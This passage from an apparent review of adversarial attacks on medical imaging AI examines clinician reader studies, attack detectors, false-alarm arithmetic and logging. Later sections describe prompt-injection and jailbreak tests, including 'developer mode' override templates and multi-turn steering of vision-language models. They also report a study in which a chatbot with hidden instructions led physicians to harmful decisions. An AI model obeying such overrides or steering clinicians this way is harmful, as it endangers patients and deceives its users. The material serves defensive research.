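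Perturbations may be harder to see in images than results from ECG tracings suggest. In a small demonstration, *ECGadv* shows the same numbers as a curve and as a strip of grey levels. A disturbance that stands out as a jagged line on the curve is much harder to see in the strip.

The pathology evidence comes from two very small tests. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) attacked a network that detects tumour cells in breast tissue. A change just large enough to move a pixel to the next grey level could make the network fail on every image. One pathologist then labelled 20 tumour images and their altered versions twice, recognising tumour in 17 and 18 of the originals, and in 18 of the altered versions both times. The paper calls the perturbations imperceptible to trained pathologists, but this test shows only that they did not affect the diagnosis. Because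 every image contained tumour, it also couldn't show whether the perturbations would make a pathologist see tumour where there was none.

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) attacked three pieces of kidney tumour slides at 50 strengths each and had one doctor say whether noise was detectable. The doctor's detection threshold was 0.19 for perturbations aimed at a ResNet and 0.13 for those aimed at a vision transformer. A strength of 0.0015, less than a hundredth of the doctor's threshold for the ResNet, reduced that model's AUC from 0.960 to 0.429. The transformer's AUC fell only to 0.827 at the same strength.

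If pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, the threshold of 0.19 is about 48 grey levels, which seems high. The interns who rated MedFocusLeak's images noticed changes of at most 16 grey levels, though they could compare the images with the originals. Stained tissue also has a lot of fine texture that can hide noise, so a smooth X-ray might give a lower threshold. Even if the true threshold were ten times lower, the attack on the ResNet would still be well below it.

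### Altered anatomy in mammograms and CT scans

Radiology has better reader studies of a different attack, in which software adds or removes a visible tumour. These studies are a useful contrast because the radiologist has something to look for.

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a breast cancer AI model on mammograms altered by generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains an image generator against a second network that learns to recognise the generator's output. The generators inserted cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and removed it from others. The model had classified 363 of the original images correctly, but it reversed its answer on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancerous tissue changed its answer for 95.5% of the cancer images, and inserting it did so for 65.5% of the normal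 images.

When a CoDA remapping hides a lesion, a radiologist who sees only the altered image might well agree with the model, but a faint perturbation leaves the lesion visible.

Five breast radiologists judged 436 mammograms as real, fake or uncertain. Half were fake, but the radiologists didn't know the proportion. They then studied 100 pairs of real and fake images, each shown with the difference between the two, and judged a new set of 440. The table gives the percentage of each kind of image that they identified correctly.

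| Reader (years of experience) | Real, before training | Altered, before training | Real, after training | Altered, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 94 | 29 | 85 | 30 |
| 2 (13) | 65 | 51 | 49 | 65 |
| 3 (12) | 100 | 35 | 97 | 51 |
| 4 (7) | 94 | 71 | 95 | 70 |
| 5 (under 1) | 61 | 44 | 65 | 27 |

Before training, readers detected 29% to 71% of the altered images, but that range means little without their results on real ones. Reader 5 detected 44% of the altered images but also failed to accept 39% of the real mammograms, which is close to guessing. Reader 3 detected fewer altered images but almost never doubted a real one. Only Reader 4 did well on both. Training helped Reader 3 substantially, made Reader 2 more suspicious of both real and altered images, and made Reader 5 worse.

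Suspicion can also lead radiologists to reject real images. In an earlier session, Zhou and colleagues showed the same radiologists 100 mammograms without saying whether any were fake. All were real, but three of the five readers accepted only 60%, 60% and 53% of them as real. One of the three was Reader 4, who later wrongly rejected only about 6% of the real images in the mixed sets. Even that lower rate would be impractical in a clinic where nearly every image is genuine. Among 10,000 mammograms with one altered image, the reader would wrongly reject about 600 and might still miss the fake.

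*Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018) seems to show that radiologists detect such forgeries more easily at higher resolution. The study used CycleGAN, a GAN that translates images from one category to another, to make healthy mammograms look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy. At 256 × 256 pixels, three radiologists told altered mammograms from originals with AUCs of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.66, so two of them did no better than chance. At 512 × 408 pixels, where the generator left a faint grid pattern, their AUCs were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97.

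But before the second reading, the radiologists learned the results of the first and roughly which artifacts to expect. That alone could explain much of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a newer generator. The two radiologists who read their images at both resolutions did better at the lower one, and Reader 1's overall accuracy was 77% at low resolution and 61% at high. The quality of the generator probably matters more than the number of pixels. Both studies used images well below clinical resolution.

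In Becker and colleagues' study, radiologists who recognised that a mammogram had been altered still could not reliably tell whether the original showed cancer. In the second reading, they recognised nearly all the altered images, but their AUC for cancer, measured against what the originals had shown, was 0.59 to 0.69 on those images, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 on the unaltered ones.

Warnings had a similarly limited effect in *CT-GAN* (2019), which added and removed lung nodules in CT scans. Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience read the scans, spending about ten minutes on each, according to *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of synthetic images in cancer research. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added nodules and called 94% of those with removed nodules healthy. After the researchers told them about the attack, the figures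 were still 60% and 87%, though these are rough because the warned readings covered only five scans of each kind. Removal was probably harder to detect because it left no nodule to inspect.

Radiologists are worse at spotting fake X-rays when they have no reason to expect them. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (March 2026) describes a test in which 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of X-rays, some of them generated entirely by ChatGPT. When the researchers asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, only seven of the 17 had recognised that synthetic images were present, as ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026) reports. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy, regardless of their years of experience. The clues were in the anatomy, such as bones that were too smooth and lungs that were too symmetrical,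 and a perturbed X-ray of a real patient doesn't contain such clues.

### Catching the wrong answer

Whether clinicians can see the noise might matter less than it seems. Zhou and colleagues argue in their introduction that an expert may easily catch an attack that uses invisible noise, because the noise leaves the anatomy unchanged. If the AI reports a large tumour in a breast that is plainly normal, the radiologist can recognise the error without seeing the noise.

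Within their limited scope, the studies of small changes support this. Han and colleagues showed their two specialists 250 pairs of original and altered tracings, and on average the specialists judged that both tracings belonged to the same class in 98.6% of pairs. The three cardiologists in *ECGadv* gave identical diagnoses every time, and the pathologist's score barely changed. In all three studies, a doctor who read the altered input without seeing the network's answer would have reached nearly the same conclusion as from the original.

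A clinician's independent reading protects the patient only when the clinician can check the model's answer by looking at the image. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that a pathologist can verify a tumour type on the slide but not a prediction of how the patient will respond to treatment, because the outcome isn't known until much later. Estimates of survival or risk can't be checked by eye either. Borderline cases are also hard to check, and a careful attacker would choose those anyway. Han and colleagues note that clinicians can't review all the tracings that smartwatches and other wearable monitors produce, so some get no independent reading.

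Catching a wrong answer also doesn't reveal that an attack caused it. The breast cancer model in Zhou and colleagues' study misclassified 75 of 438 untouched mammograms (17%) and missed about 40% of the cancers. A radiologist who disagreed with it on an attacked image could reasonably blame ordinary error. The patient would get the right diagnosis, but the attacker could go on to target other patients. A high confidence score doesn't rule out an attack either. Han and colleagues published an adversarial example in which the network classified a normal heart rhythm as atrial fibrillation with 100% confidence.

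### When the reader has already seen the AI's answer

The argument for a human check depends on the radiologist forming an opinion independently of the AI. But the AI's result is often on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan, which creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues measured how AI suggestions affect radiologists' reading of mammograms. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones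 46%.

This study tested wrong AI suggestions rather than attacked images, but a radiologist would find the two hard to tell apart, because an invisible perturbation leaves the image looking ordinary and makes the AI's suggestion wrong. If the result carries over to attacked images, radiologists who start from the AI's answer will miss many of the errors they would catch if they read the image independently.

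A much larger experiment, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, posted in October 2026), tested an AI that actively misled its users. In it, 225 physicians from 42 countries worked through cases from neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions, with the help of a chatbot. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one that made it steer them towards the correct option and one that made it steer them towards a harmful option. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

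| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |
| Harmful decisions (%) | 2 | 49 |
| Correct decisions (%) | 83 | 25 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions under the harmful instructions, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected that it was steering them. Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians, even though the cases came from their own field.

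The experiment used dialogue rather than images, so its figures don't measure the effect of an adversarial perturbation. A chatbot with harmful instructions can choose its arguments and answer objections, while an attacked classifier only gives a wrong label. Vision-language models fall somewhere in between. A model that misreads a perturbed scan can write a fluent report based on the error and defend it when the clinician asks a question, even without any instruction to deceive. It is still unknown whether this persuades radiologists as effectively as the chatbot does, and the question is fairly urgent because many such models are in use.

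The radiologist could record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. This should preserve the independence that the check depends on, but it loses some of the time the AI was supposed to save. It is also impossible where the AI decides which scans a radiologist reads first, or at all.

### Ordinary explanations and clean copies

Even when a clinician notices something odd, such as a faint band across the lung or blotchy colour on a slide, tampering is rarely the sensible explanation. As an invented example, suppose that one scan in 20 shows an odd texture for ordinary reasons, that an attacker has altered one in 100,000, and that every altered scan shows the same texture. Only about one odd-looking scan in 5,000 would then be the result of an attack, so a radiologist who blamed the scanner would almost always be right. The cardiologists who suspected instrument noise were reasoning in the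 same way.

Training also makes these perturbations easier to miss. Radiologists learn to recognise artifacts so that they can read past them, and if they report them at all, they report them as a technical fault. If the artifact is bad enough for the hospital to repeat the scan, the new image won't contain the old perturbation. But an attacker can avoid a repeat scan by keeping the change mild enough to leave the image readable.

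The attacker may also alter only the model's copy of the scan, in which case the radiologist sees an untouched image and cannot detect the alteration, however skilled they are. The radiologist's own reading is then more trustworthy, even if the attacker has changed the anatomy in the model's copy. A radiologist who reads the clean scan independently is therefore well placed to reject the model's wrong answer, but is unlikely to discover what caused it. Someone would have to retrieve the model's copy and compare it with the clean scan, which software can do better than the eye. The liver-screening server described earlier deletes its copy after a week, so the copy would have to be retrieved before then.

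## What automated detectors catch, and how often they raise false alarms

Software can examine the vectors inside the model that an attack is designed to change, which radiologists cannot see. Detectors based on these vectors have separated attacked medical images from clean ones almost perfectly. But most of the tests left out harmless images that look unusual, which are the ones that would cause false alarms in a hospital.

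### Kernel density and other early detectors

Ma and colleagues built four kinds of detector for the retinal, chest X-ray and skin classifiers they had attacked. They attacked images that each classifier had labelled correctly and recorded its internal features for the clean and attacked versions. They trained the detectors on some of these images and tested them on the rest.

One of the best detectors used kernel density, which measures how crowded an image's neighbourhood is in the network's feature space. Each image x has a feature vector z(x), taken from near the end of the network, and images that the network treats alike have vectors close together. If the network assigns x to class k, the detector compares z(x) with the vectors of the training images in that class, X_k:

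$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image with the same vector as x adds 1 to the sum. One at a distance of σ adds 0.37, and one at 3σ adds only about 0.0001. The density is therefore high only if x has many close neighbours, and a low density is suspicious.

A conventional attack is designed only to raise the loss, with no constraint keeping the image's features close to those of real images. The altered image's features can therefore fall in a region where the network gives the wrong class a high score but few real images of that class are found. Ma and colleagues think this stands out more in medicine because the networks learn simple features from medical images, so even a small distortion makes an image an outlier. They also mapped the regions that most influenced each answer. In photographs,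 an attack shifted these regions to another part of the same object, such as from a cat's ear to its face, but in medical images it shifted them from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The table gives each detector's lowest AUC against four white-box attacks. The random forest and the support vector machine are standard classifiers that used the features themselves as input, coarsely rounded for the support vector machine. The local dimensionality measure is based on the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours.

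| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Support vector machine | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Local dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Nearly all of these lowest values come from the single-step attack. This fits the explanation, because attacks that repeat the step probably push the features further from those of real images. Ma and colleagues report that such detectors often score below 0.80 against some attacks on photographs. The skin results are less certain than the others because that test had at most 107 original images.

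In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) tested five detectors on chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two were networks that examined the image itself, and three were simpler classifiers that used features from such a network. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.004, about one grey level, the best detector correctly classified all CT images, all mammograms and 90% of MRI scans as clean or attacked. A random forest classified only 67% of mammograms correctly.

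All five detectors did worse on fainter attacks. Training them on fainter attacks helped until the differences became too small to learn. Joel and colleagues note that very faint attacks also fool the classifier less often, so the attacks a detector misses tend to be less harmful. Their accuracy figures combine missed attacks with false alarms. If half of the MRI detector's errors were false alarms, it would have flagged one clean scan in ten.

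Later work showed that attackers who design a perturbation with such a detector in mind can defeat it.

### Three detectors from late 2026

Only one of the three newest detectors has results on medical images. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes this detector, which adds faint random noise to an image eight times and measures how much the model's answer typically changes. It flags the image if the change is more than twice the standard deviation found on clean images. It doesn't need a second model or examples of attacks.

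The test ran four white-box attacks against three networks on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. On average, the method caught 94.8% of attacked images and flagged 3.0% of clean ones. Detection averaged 96% to 97% on X-rays and MRI, and 92% on retinal photographs. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for single-step attacks on one of the retinal networks.

These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the model's answer and images the model had misclassified before any attack. When Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska included both for one X-ray network, detection fell to 86.1%, with false alarms at 3.0%. Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable if the aim is to prevent wrong diagnoses. But a hospital can't leave out the images its model misclassifies, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

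The same problem affects their best figures for that network, 98.0% detection with 1.8% false alarms. These cover only the 429 of 624 X-rays on which the model's original answer was close to the correct one. A hospital would need the unaltered X-ray and the right diagnosis to select those images.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say the method works because the noise swamps the much fainter perturbation, but that can't be the whole reason. In the linear model described earlier, adding noise leaves the perturbation in the image, so it would still shift the score by the full amount. The method must therefore depend on how real networks depart from linearity, which may differ between networks. The best noise level did vary, from 2% to 5% of the brightness range. They also say that nobody could craft an attack that gets around the detector, but they don't test one.

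The second October detector, from Vashagh and Razavi-Far's *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), is for CLIP-style vision-language models, the kind that CoDA attacked. It compares each image with 70 general text descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. The match scores form a profile of the image. The detector reduces this profile to 43 numbers, including how far it lies from the profiles of clean images and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network then classifies the image as clean or attacked.

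All the test images were everyday photographs. The detector's AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1.00 on the type of attack it had trained on, and between 0.90 and nearly 1.00 on other types. In one test, it caught 92.9% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. When attackers took the detector into account, its average AUC fell to 0.79 on one set of photographs and 0.84 on another. Four older detectors did worse in the same test, with averages between 0.65 and 0.75.

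It isn't clear how well this detector would work on scans. An X-ray matches "food" and "vehicle" about equally badly, so a medical version would probably need medical descriptions. The most helpful features measured stability under small shifts, blur and contrast changes. Hospital software makes similar changes all the time, so the detector would need testing on routinely processed scans.

In November, the same two researchers published a detector trained against informed attackers. Their method, described in *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), leaves the original classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. They train the verifier on clean images and on attacked images designed to mislead both networks. The software raises an alarm if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. They set the threshold to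 flag about 5% of clean images, and in tests it flagged 5.1% to 5.6%.

The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that the verifier caught when the attacker knew about it. The first three columns of results are for attacks that changed no pixel by more than 8 grey levels. The last column is for attacks that instead limited the total size of the change. The verifier was not trained on attacks of this kind.

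| Photographs | Verifier, 1% false alarms | Verifier, 5% false alarms | Best older detector, 5% false alarms | Verifier, unfamiliar attack, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small objects) | 21.5 | 38.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 24.8 | 41.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| STL-10 (larger objects) | 29.0 | 46.9 | 0.2 | 62.0 |

Flagging 5% of images at random would catch 5% of attacks. All the older detectors caught fewer than that, so the attackers had made their images look more normal than the clean ones. The verifier did better, but it still missed more than half of the attacks it was trained to detect. On two of the three datasets, it caught fewer of the unfamiliar attacks than random flagging would.

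The improvement came from training against informed attackers. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that step, the verifier's AUC for detecting attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.79 to 0.01. The method is named for its activation signatures, patterns in the classifier's features that mark genuine members of a class, but removing them raised the AUC slightly, to 0.83.

These results help show how far to trust the radiology detector's 94.8%, which was measured against attackers who didn't know the detector was there. A hospital can keep its detector secret, but relying on that would be unwise, particularly if the detector is a commercial product or follows a published method.

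### Why clean images are the wrong comparison

The tests on medical images by Ma, Joel and Malatyński and their co-authors share a more basic flaw. They compare attacked images with clean images from the same collection, so a detector can pass by recognising that something has changed an image, even if it cannot distinguish an attack from the other changes found in nearly every hospital image.

Detectors based on internal features are partly protected against this mistake, because faint random changes probably disturb the features less than an attack of the same size. But a new window setting or a different reconstruction changes the image much more, and might well push the features into a sparse region of feature space. Kernel density would then be low even for a scan that nobody had attacked.

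The few papers that test detectors on harmless changes report mixed results, and none used radiology images. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes testing its detector on CIFAR-C, a set of small photographs altered by noise, blur, brightness changes, JPEG compression and other corruptions. It concludes that the detector doesn't mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but the only result it reports is 96.4% accuracy on random noise. Random noise may be the easiest case, since it is the harmless change least likely to match anything the model is sensitive to.

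JPEG compression seems harder for detectors to handle. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) studied a detector for face images that applies a light smoothing filter and measures how much a model's score changes. It separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.98, depending on the attack, but the signal collapsed at JPEG quality 70. Ordinary compression could hide an attack from such a detector, which is a problem for a hospital that receives images through web uploads.

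*USAD* (2026) reports a more careful test of a detector that judges images in batches. The harmless images came from CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble an older set as closely as possible. The detector caught every attacked batch and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the harmless ones. That is a fairly high rate for such a mild difference, and two hospitals' scans may differ far more. The paper also shows how to correct for this by setting the threshold on the new photographs so that the detector flags only 1%, 3% or 5% of them. However, judging whole batches is of little use if an attacker alters one patient's scan.

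False alarms can also depend on seemingly minor choices in training. In pathology, some programs look for folds, bubbles and blur by learning what clean tissue looks like and flagging everything else. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (2026) traces most of one program's false alarms to the step that separates tissue from empty glass when building the training set. Replacing that step cut false alarms on clean slides more than sixfold without making the program miss more artifacts. The original training set seems to have had too little tissue with a lot of clear space, since methods that included more of it produced fewer false alarms. An attack detector could likewise raise false alarms on any kind of normal scan missing from its training set.

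Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that errors under attack and errors under random noise have the same underlying cause. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence consider testing it on ordinary image corruptions too.

### A fairer test

A fair test would give the detector four kinds of image: clean scans, scans with harmless changes, attacked scans, and attacked scans that have gone through the same harmless changes. The harmless group matters most and should include at least the following:

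- scans saved again as JPEGs at several quality settings;
- scans shown with other windows that radiologists really use;
- scans with more noise, or a different noise texture, from lower doses and other reconstruction settings;
- scans from a scanner model and a hospital that contributed nothing to the training data.

The harmless changes should also be as large as the attacks. Otherwise, a detector could pass the test by measuring only the size of the change, which fails in practice. For CoDA, the natural control applies the same shading, windowing and compression with random settings and the same SSIM limit. If a detector flags the control images as often as the attacked ones, it has detected the processing but not the attacker's choice of settings.

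Some of the material for a fair test already exists. Mouton and colleagues used MedMNIST-C, a public set of medical images with changed contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression, although they used it to measure how well classifiers cope with these changes. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a set of brain MRI scans with simulated head motion, ghosting, uneven brightness, stripes and noise, with 75 scans for each type of artifact. Real data would be better than simulations. The five reconstructions that Schuppert and colleagues made of each CT examination are what a fair test needs, because they are genuine but different images of the same patient.

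The MRI set also shows that whether an alarm is false depends on the detector's purpose. Its creators wanted software to flag scans with motion and stripes, because a diagnostic model may fail on them. An attack detector that flagged the same scans would be raising false alarms. A hospital might want both warnings, but it should keep them separate, because a scan with motion needs to be repeated and a manipulated scan needs an investigation.

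Evaluations should report false-alarm rates separately for each kind of harmless change. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of scans from a hospital's existing machines and every scan from a new machine that supplies 5% of the hospital's scans. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 6%. A reader who saw only that figure might think the detector was slightly oversensitive and miss that it is useless for the new machine.

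### Asking another AI model to judge the image

A hospital could also show the image to a general-purpose AI model and ask whether it looks authentic. Chen and colleagues tried this with CoDA's altered images, using the looser SSIM limit of 0.80. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, as well as two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma.

Chen and colleagues asked each model whether the image could plausibly have come from clinical scanning and delivery, regardless of any disease. In a single response, the model had to give a first judgement and its confidence, cite one piece of technical evidence, respond to a challenge from an imagined colleague and then make a final decision. From these responses, the researchers could also count contradictions, confident errors and cases where a model stuck to a wrong answer.

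The general-purpose models were fairly reliable on unaltered images but much less accurate on CoDA's, and they often made high-confidence errors. The medical models scored 0% on altered MRI, X-ray and CT images. Chen and colleagues conclude that medical training alone doesn't make a model able to assess authenticity reliably.

The researchers wanted the altered images flagged, so a score of 0% means the medical models must have labeled all of them plausible. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score about 50%. A model that labeled every image plausible would score 0% on altered images and 100% on unaltered ones.

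The 0% can count as a failure of the models or as a sign that the attack is realistic, but it is hard to see how it can be both. Chen and colleagues designed CoDA's images to be clinically plausible. If they succeeded, a model that calls such an image plausible has answered correctly. If the models should have flagged the images, then the images weren't as plausible as the researchers say.

Some of the images probably deserved a flag, because CoDA's blending step has no counterpart in a hospital. But a single image may not contain enough information to show that someone chose its settings with bad intent. A better experiment would mix CoDA's images with randomly processed ones and check whether the models flag CoDA's more often. If they don't, the images may lack the necessary evidence, and a more capable model might not help.

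### How many alarms a hospital could investigate

Even a detector that passed a fair test could be impractical, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose a hospital system performs 200,000 imaging studies a year and someone manipulates 10 of them. These numbers are invented, as nobody knows the true rate. A detector that catches 95% of manipulated studies and flags 1% of the others would raise 9.5 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. In general, if p is the share of studies that are manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

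$$\frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)} = \frac{9.5}{9.5 + 1{,}999.9} \approx 0.47\%$$

Staff would have to investigate more than 200 alarms to find one manipulated study. They would get five or six alarms a day, and after a few months without a real one, they would probably start dismissing them unread. The radiology detector, with a detection rate of 94.8% and a false alarm rate of 3.0%, would raise about 6,000 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in about 630 would be real.

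Catching all ten manipulated studies would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.47% to 0.50%, so the false-alarm rate has to fall. The second and third columns below show how far. These columns keep the detection rate at 95%, which is optimistic because the detector also misses more attacks when the threshold is stricter. The last two columns account for the extra missed attacks, using a detector with an AUC of 0.98 whose scores follow bell curves of equal width for manipulated and unmanipulated studies.

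| False-alarm rate | False alarms a year | Real alarms, if detection stays at 95% | Detection with an AUC of 0.98 | Real alarms with an AUC of 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 72% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 4.5% | 43% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 32% | 21% | 9.4% |
| 0.005% | 10 | 49% | 16% | 14% |

A false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, or one study in 10,000, would make the alarms usable. Staff would get an alarm about every two weeks, and if the detector still caught 95% of manipulated studies, about a third of the alarms would be real. Achieving both rates would require an AUC of about 0.9999 under the bell-curve assumption. Even a detector with an AUC of 0.98 would catch only two of the ten manipulated studies at that false-alarm rate.

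Proving that a detector is this good would also be hard. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, a hospital would have to run the detector on about 30,000 unmanipulated studies with no false alarms. The X-ray test set in the radiology detector's evaluation had 624 images. The 30,000 studies would also have to be representative of the hospital's future studies, and the next scanner update could make the result obsolete.

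Requiring two detectors to agree is unlikely to prevent false alarms on scans from an unfamiliar machine, because such scans are likely to trigger both. Two detectors with false-alarm rates of 1% would have a combined rate of 0.01% only if their mistakes were unrelated.

Today's detectors are more useful when there is already a reason to suspect manipulation. If an investigator has narrowed the search to 1,000 studies that include all ten manipulated ones, the same detector, which catches 95% of manipulated studies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, would raise about 10 false alarms and 9.5 true ones. An insurer could also count alarms by clinic. A clinic that submits 200 honest images should trigger about two alarms, and the chance of ten or more is less than 1 in 20,000 if false alarms are independent. A clinic that had altered ten of its 200 images would trigger about eleven. An unusual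 scanner could produce just as many, so the insurer would have to rule that out first.

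## Why logs expose text attacks more readily than image attacks

An investigator who suspects that someone has manipulated an AI model would probably start with its logs, the records of what users submitted and what the model answered. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, the study that changed answers with smooth patterns, states in its abstract that logging can often detect text attacks, whereas altered images can pass for the results of harmless processing. This is a starting point for the study, and the abstract reports no test of it. Other studies support the claim for text that contains an obvious instruction, but not for text in general.

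### The closest measurements

Nobody seems to have compared text logs with image logs in a hospital. The closest test concerns prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions for web agents, AI programs that browse websites and act on what they find there. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and Xu, 2025) tested text and image detectors on harmless and malicious web content. Some detectors caught explicit written instructions and visible image changes with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when an attack contained no explicit instruction or changed the pixels imperceptibly. Detection depended on whether the attack left a readable or visible sign, which some text attacks don't.

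Results in *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) seem to contradict the claim that logs expose text attacks more readily than image attacks. Li and Li gave general-purpose vision-language models four worked examples and asked them to judge whether an input was malicious. The best accuracy was 90.9% on text and 99.3% on images. With instructions written for web pages, the best model also caught 99.8% of 500 attacks that imperceptibly alter a page's pixels.

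These figures probably don't apply to scans. The model was instructed that real websites mostly use flat, clean colours and that texture usually indicates an attack, but almost every scan has texture. The harmless images were also a poor comparison because 1,000 of them were photographs of yoga poses, so a detector could do well just by distinguishing those photographs from web pages.

### What a log contains

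Logged prompts take up little space, and software can search thousands of them for a phrase. *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) tests medical models with about 3,000 crude text attacks, made by combining 200 questions based on radiology reports with two to four templates in each of ten categories. Some templates tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and others tell it that it is in a "developer mode". A search for the fixed wording of at most 40 templates would find nearly all 3,000 prompts. An adversarial perturbation usually differs from one image to the next, so there is no fixed pattern to search for.

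Software can also compare the claims in readable text with other information. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes such a check for false notes inserted into a medical record by an attacker. One step picks out passages that interpret the case, and another keeps them only if the model can confirm them from the rest of the record. The check rejected 87% of the injected text, and the defence intervened in only about 1% of clean records. Without the first step, a false note could serve as evidence for itself, and one attack that appealed to an expert consensus succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

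The check also removes true notes that the model can't confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the defence, but only to 52% with it.

A perturbation contains no claim that software could check in this way. The stored image looks normal, and the log usually has no original to compare it with. Many systems also store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. But if the system computes the hash after someone has altered the image, the hash will match the altered file. A hash also cannot show why someone changed a file.

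Logging images takes far more storage than logging text, but the amount is manageable for an organisation that already archives every scan. A CT scan of 85 slices takes up about 45 megabytes uncompressed, tens of thousands of times as much as a 200-word prompt, and 200,000 such scans a year come to about 9 terabytes. Storing exactly what the model received would take more, about 200 megabytes per scan for MedGemma 1.5.

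Privacy is a bigger obstacle. *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* points out that patient identifiers can appear both in a DICOM file's header and in the picture itself. US and European privacy law requires researchers to remove them before sharing images. Prompts can contain patient details too, so a hospital has to protect both kinds of log, but removing identifiers from a picture changes its pixels. *OsiriXGPT*, a plug-in that connects a radiology viewer to outside AI models, masks text labels in the image to reduce the risk of sharing them. If the outside company logs what it receives, its copy will differ from the hospital's because of the masking, which makes a malicious change harder to find.

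### Text attacks that look like ordinary messages

Searching the log for known phrases fails if the attacker writes like a busy clinician, and someone reading it would see only a hurried question. Medghalchi, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *When Minor Edits Matter*, used a language model to rewrite questions about ultrasound images with the typos, shorthand and vague wording common in clinical messages. They report that these small changes can meaningfully alter the answers of medical vision-language models.

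Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when nobody intends it to. *PSF-Med* (2026) tests whether a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same question about a medical image. On its hardest pairs, leading models typically changed their answer about one time in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since superseded, did so on 9.7% of about 6,200 pairs. An attacker who tried several wordings and kept the most harmful one, much as CoDA does with image settings, would presumably change the answer more often.

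A conversation can also mislead a model gradually. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSIA*, built an attack that steers a dialogue about a chest X-ray over several turns until the model exaggerates or hides an important finding. Each message is meant to look clinically plausible. The attack succeeded 76.67% of the time on average against GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, and according to the paper, this kind of drift can avoid explicit safety mechanisms. A person reading the whole conversation could still notice it, because an investigator can start from the wrong answer and read backwards, whereas a safety filter may judge each message separately.

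The most harmful messages may be the hardest to search for. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, follow-up messages reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on medical questions from 91.2% to as low as 13.5%. Messages that added misleading context often lowered accuracy more than messages that directly suggested a wrong answer.

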